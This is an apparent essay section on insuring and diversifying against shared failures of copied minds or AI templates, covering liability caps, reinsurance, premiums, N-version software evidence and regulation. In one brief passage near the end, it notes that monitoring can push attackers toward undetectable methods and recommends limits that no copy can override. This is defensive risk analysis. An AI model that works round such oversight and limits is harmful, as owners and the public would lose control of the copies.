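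A state can borrow after a disaster and repay the debt over decades. Spread over 50 years, losing a year's output costs about 2% of that output annually, plus interest. But an owner who expects a rescue has less reason to prevent the failure. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the US government's support for terrorism insurance has had this effect. A state could reduce the problem by charging owners in advance for the promise of a rescue and requiring them to use several templates in return.

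The United States combines these methods for nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers pay about the first $500 million of claims from an accident, and the whole industry pays up to about $13 billion more. The act limits the companies' liability to those two layers and leaves the government to deal with anything beyond them. This persuaded insurers to enter the market and utilities to build plants. But a cap on liability gives owners less reason to be careful. If an owner's copies could do $1 trillion of damage to other people, but the owner can never owe more than $100 billion, avoiding the failure is worth only a tenth as much to the owner as to everyone together.

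The layers also depend on the other operators being able to pay after an accident at one plant. For copied minds, the second layer would work only if the contributors used different templates.

A promise made in advance may also protect the copies that haven't failed. After the 2001 attacks, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies, and airlines and builders could no longer meet their lenders' insurance requirements. Flights and large construction projects stopped until the government intervened. After a shared failure, insurers might similarly withdraw cover from every template at once. Owners would then have to stop healthy copies when the economy most needed them.

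### When a policy cannot pay

An insurer may employ copies of the same template it insures. The staff who assess claims would then fail along with the customers. The staff who set premiums could also misprice the risk years earlier if they cannot recognize a flaw they share. An insurer should therefore have enough people, or minds from another template, to value and pay claims without the copies it covers.

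A shared failure may also reduce the value of the insurer's investments. Trout and colleagues note that insurers invest heavily in assets that follow the general economy, and that companies tied to AI account for about three quarters of the gains in the main US share index since ChatGPT appeared. In the running example, the insurer's resources cover only about half its claims after a shared failure. If it holds those resources as shares that lose half their value in the same failure, it can pay only about a quarter of the claims. Government bonds would be safer, provided the government's revenue doesn't depend on the same copies.

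Buying policies from several companies might not help either. Insurers pass part of their risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers, and in the cyber market they pass on about half the premiums. An owner with five policies could be relying on one reinsurer. A regulator would have to trace each policy to the company that would finally pay the claim, then find out which template does that company's work and what the company's assets would be worth without that template.

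No choice of insurer or investments can make up for a large enough loss of production. If copies of one template produce 90% of everything in an economy and stop for a year, the producers of the other 10% cannot replace what the copies would have made. Insurance can change who gets the remaining food and electricity, but it cannot produce more of either. An owner would do better with a contract that supplies working minds from another template, and the hardware to run them, than with a policy that pays money.

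### Would premiums lead owners to diversify?

Insurers could encourage owners to use different templates by charging each owner for what their copies add to losses in the insurer's worst years. Suppose there are a billion copies, half from one popular template and the rest from 50 others with ten million copies each. Each template has an independent 0.5% chance a year of a shared failure. A year in which the popular template fails is certain to be among the worst 1%, but the failure of a small template usually isn't serious enough to put a year in that group. Owners using the popular template would pay about 6.5% of output, and owners using the others about 1.7%.

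That difference is far larger than the discounts insurers give now. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers reduce premiums by up to about 40% for good safety reports, and cyber-insurers by up to 25% for good security. They also describe how American insurers used claims to find safer practices in anesthesia and cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted them. Anesthesia deaths fell tenfold between the 1970s and the 1990s, though better equipment and drugs probably contributed.

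Böhme found that a rare computer system needs enough insured users before its premiums fall below the dominant system's, even though he assumed that the rare system's users have independent losses. If each user has a 10% chance of loss and the correlation on the dominant system is 0.1, the rare system needs about 80 insured users. If the correlation is 0.01, it needs about 5,000. Recruiting more users doesn't help a new template, because even a few copies can all fail together. A new template gets the low premium only from an insurer that also covers many other templates.

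Competition between insurers could also remove the incentive. An insurer that ignores shared failure could charge 1% where a careful rival charges 6.5%, and it would look well run in 199 years out of 200, on average. Trout and colleagues say that such competition weakened cyber-insurers' standards before a surge of ransomware in 2020 and 2021 forced premiums up. Regulators could prevent this undercutting by setting a minimum chance of shared failure that every insurer must assume.

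Even careful insurers charge owners only for the losses their policies cover. Nagaraj and Lee show that when failures spread from one owner's agents to another's, each owner spends too little on prevention because some of the benefit goes to others. They see this as an argument for regulation. Compulsory insurance that covers damage to others would make owners bear some of that cost, and Böhme thought it might also shift the market toward less common systems.

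He left open whether premiums could outweigh the forces that made one system dominant. For copied minds, that depends on how much better the best template is than the alternatives. In the example, switching to a less common template saves about 4.7% of a year's output, so an owner would switch if the alternative produced 2% less but not 10% less.

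## What redundancy costs and how much to buy

An owner who uses several templates pays for them every year, but in the running example the disaster they guard against happens once in 200 years. Whether the extra templates are worth buying depends mostly on how productive they are and how many flaws they share with the first.

### What an owner pays for

Each additional template requires scanning and training another person, or training another AI model. If each template takes a million copy-years of work to make and lasts ten years, going from one template to ten would use about 0.09% of the yearly output of a billion copies. It would use 90% of the output of a company with a million copies, so small owners would have to rent templates that others had made.

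If using ten templates lowers average output by 5% because some are less productive, a billion copies lose 50 million copy-years of work every year, more than fifty times the cost of making the templates. An owner can reduce this loss by giving each template the job it does best. But each occupation then depends on one template again, so a flaw in that template can disable all the owner's accountants or all its electricians at once.

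Each template also needs its own tests and repairs, and owners learn less about each one. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, by the essayist Gwern, explains why by imagining a world where people reproduce by cloning. Every member of a clan helps the others learn about their shared weaknesses. If the clan is prone to an illness, members watch for it from birth, and a teacher who has taught thousands of identical students knows what the next one will misunderstand. Gwern estimates that a clan could run 10 to 100 times as many experiments of a given quality as an organization with the same number of unrelated people. The lessons may not apply to other clans, so dividing a population among ten templates leaves each with about a tenth of the experience.

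That matters less for very large populations. A weakness that appears in one copy in a million each year would still appear about a hundred times a year among 100 million copies, which should be enough to study it. More experience also wouldn't help with a trigger that no copy has met.

Ten thousand reserve minds would cost a population of a billion about 0.001% of its output, but keeping spare hardware ready for a tenth of the population could cost roughly 2.5% to 10%. The second estimate is based on Hanson's expectation that wages will fall to between one and four times the cost of the hardware and its utilities.

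Minds from different clans may also trust each other less than minds from the same clan do, and Hanson expects the main clans to discriminate against rarer ones. Mixed teams might therefore need more contracts and checking. But less trust is an advantage for auditors and inspectors. Hanson thinks favoritism within clans could make professional experts unreliable, and an auditor from another clan has less reason to be lenient.

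### What engineers have paid

Engineers have paid for this kind of redundancy in software for decades. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the cost of N independent versions of a program at around N times the cost of one, though it adds that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. The ratio was lower in a 1980s project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to shut down a nuclear reactor. One version took nearly 1,000 hours and all three took nearly 2,300, not counting the time spent testing the programs against each other.

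Several versions can also make testing cheaper, because engineers can run them on the same inputs and investigate any disagreement. Bishop (1995) reports in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that this method found 31 of 33 faults when researchers repeated the reactor project. An owner could compare templates in the same way, but would miss errors that the templates share. All the faults left in the original reactor programs came from gaps and ambiguities in the specification, and two of them affected two programs each.

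Aircraft makers have had mixed experience with the cost of separately written programs. On the Airbus A310, separate teams wrote two programs for different processors, and the wing flaps move only if the programs agree. The developers reckoned that writing two programs hadn't raised the total cost, partly because comparing them replaced some of the testing. It also helped that a disagreement only locks the flaps, and the plane can land with them locked.

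Boeing started the main flight-control program for its 777 with three teams. The teams asked for so many clarifications that the work slowed, and Boeing finally had one team write a single program for all three computers, according to an unnamed source in The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995). Better instructions might have reduced the delay. Bishop reports that teams in one NASA experiment asked an average of 150 questions each, while teams in a later experiment asked 11.

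US nuclear power policy from the early 1990s required plant designers to assume that a digital protection system could fail in all its channels at once, and to provide a different way of doing any safety job that this would disable. Campbell (2022), in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, argues for the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute that the extra equipment, engineering and maintenance have discouraged plants from replacing obsolete controls. He gives no dollar figure, and the institute's members pay for the equipment, so they have an interest in a looser rule. He does have some evidence that new controls are better, since digital upgrades to equipment outside the protection system at one utility cut the related emergency shutdowns by 74% to 95%.

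The regulator's staff partly agreed. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) asked the commissioners to accept some designs without a different kind of automatic backup if a risk analysis justified it. Veil describes the 2023 policy change in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*.

The software engineer Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three ordinary programs are better than one very good program for the same money, and that the advantage grows as the programs improve. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked his argument against two experiments. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single program failed on average 19 times as often as a majority vote of three, and the better programs often gained more from voting. In the other experiment, voting reduced failures by a factor of about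 2 to 64 depending on the conditions, and better programs tended to gain less. An owner therefore can't assume that buying a second template is better than spending the same money on improving the first.

### Ten templates in the running example

Suppose the owner of a billion copies considers replacing one template with ten independent ones, which would lower average output by 5%. The insurance premium would fall from 6.5% of output to 2.6%, saving 3.9%. The owner would still lose a net 1.1% of output each year, so the lower premium alone doesn't justify the change.

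The table shows the owner's annual gain or loss, as a percentage of output, under other assumptions. The first column gives the share of each template's failures caused by a flaw common to all ten.

| Failures from a common flaw | Output 1% lower | Output 2% lower | Output 5% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.9 | +1.9 | −1.1 |
| 20% | +2.0 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| 40% | +1.2 | +0.2 | −2.8 |
| 80% | −0.6 | −1.6 | −4.6 |

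The answer also depends on the chance of a shared failure. If each template has a 1% chance a year instead of 0.5%, ten independent templates save 8.6% in premiums, which easily makes up for a 5% loss of output. If the chance is 0.1%, they save almost nothing.

These premiums account only for the owner's lost output. Suppose that other people also suffer if every copy fails, but not if some templates keep working. Ten independent templates nearly eliminate the 0.5% annual chance that every copy fails. If they lower output by 5%, they are worth buying when the harm to others exceeds about 2.2 years of the population's output. That threshold rises to about nine years if 40% of failures come from a flaw that all the templates share, and to about 46 years if 80% do.

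A failure that permanently ended production could cost that much. If people value each year's output 5% less than the previous year's, all future output is worth about 20 years of output today. Ten templates would then be worth their cost even with 40% of failures in common, but not with 80%. At 80%, the money would be better spent on finding templates that share fewer failures.

The owner can also use different templates only where a failure would do the most harm. If a twentieth of the copies run hospitals, power stations and other critical services, staffing those services with ten other templates, each 5% less productive, would reduce total output by 0.25%. The premium would fall by about 0.2% of output, which would nearly offset the loss. The rest of the workforce could still fail together, but the critical services would keep running.

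Improving the main template may be worth even more. Halving the annual chance of a shared failure would cut the premium from 6.5% to 3.7%, so it would be worth spending up to 27 million copy-years a year on testing and repair. Halving the length of each failure would save the same amount. An owner can practice recovering faster, but it could never confirm from its own records that testing had halved such a small chance of failure.

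### Why private owners buy too little

Much of the loss from a shared failure would fall on people who don't own any copies, such as patients and electricity users, but the owner would pay the whole cost of using less productive templates. An owner who goes bankrupt can also leave part of the damage unpaid.

Owners also spend too little on prevention when failures spread between them. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a firm counts the harm that comes back to it through its contacts but ignores the harm it passes on, so a firm underspends most when its failures can spread to many others, directly or through a chain of contacts.

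In a simulation of 200 firms, each linked to about six others, the best level of prevention for the group was more than three times what the firms chose, and a rule requiring that level cut total harm by 39.1%. The inputs are invented, so the percentage is only an illustration. The more useful result is that each firm's best choice stays the same whatever the others do. A voluntary agreement would therefore be unstable, because every firm could gain by quietly spending less on prevention.

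Competition also discourages owners from choosing a less productive template for safety. Hanson expects competition among ems to eliminate less productive businesses quickly, so an owner who gave up even 1% of output for safety might go out of business before the disaster that would have justified the sacrifice. The popular template would also gather the most experience, which would widen its lead.

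Owners who judge the risk from past incidents may also buy too little redundancy. Nagaraj and Lee note that criminals who want money usually prefer weakly defended targets to a heavily guarded model that everyone shares. Most recorded attacks are therefore poor evidence about an attacker who wants to disable the whole population.

### Rules that could correct this

A regulator could limit any one template's share of critical posts. The limit has to be lower than the share of staff that the service can lose and still function. One objection is that the rule guarantees work for inferior minds, which gives their makers less reason to improve them. Owners could also evade the limit by presenting fine-tuned versions of one template as different minds, so the regulator would have to test whether those versions fail together.

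Mandatory reserves interfere less with everyday work, because the best template can keep almost all the jobs. But reserve minds that never serve customers may get worse without anyone noticing, and an owner has an incentive to buy the cheapest reserve that meets the rule. The regulator would need to order unannounced drills, which would interrupt useful work.

Liability lets owners decide how to prevent harm, but it works well only for losses they can pay for. It may also entrench older templates, because insurers and courts will find a mind with a long record easier to defend than a better mind with no record.

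Nagaraj and Lee suggest a surcharge that rises as more users come to rely on one model, and direct supervision of the company that supplies it. A surcharge seems better than a strict limit for ordinary jobs, because a template that is 20% better can still be worth using despite the surcharge. For hospitals and power stations a limit is safer, since a regulator who sets the surcharge too low would find out only after a failure. Either rule would be hard to enforce if owners could move their copies to a country without it.

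### Where to spend first

An owner with a limited budget should begin by removing powers that the copies do not need. A payment limit that no copy can override works even if the flaw is unknown, and it reduces output only slightly. Nagaraj and Lee argue that removing such a power also removes an attacker's reason to try. In their model, monitoring can push attackers toward methods that the monitors cannot detect, and against a capable enough attacker the best monitoring budget is zero. That result assumes that such methods exist and that the attacker redirects a fixed amount of effort. It doesn't apply to accidents, so canary trials, staggered starts and firebreaks should come next. Groups separated by firebreaks need separate credentials, or one stolen password could let an attacker into all of them.

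The next purchase should be a small reserve made from a different template, with archives and hardware it can reach without help. If the template takes a million copy-years to make and the reserve halves the length of a shared failure, the reserve saves an average of 2.5 million copy-years a year. On average, it would save more in its first year than the template took to make, even before any saving in premiums. The same template can supply auditors and the people who approve repairs.

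After that, the owner should use several templates in critical services, where a small loss of output protects the most people. The owner should repair known flaws in the main template immediately, but the search for unknown flaws could use any amount of money, so it should compete with these other measures for funds. Replacing much of the ordinary workforce comes last because it reduces output the most. In the running example, it is worthwhile only if using ten templates lowers output by less than about 4%, or less than about 2% if 40% of the templates' failures come from a shared flaw.
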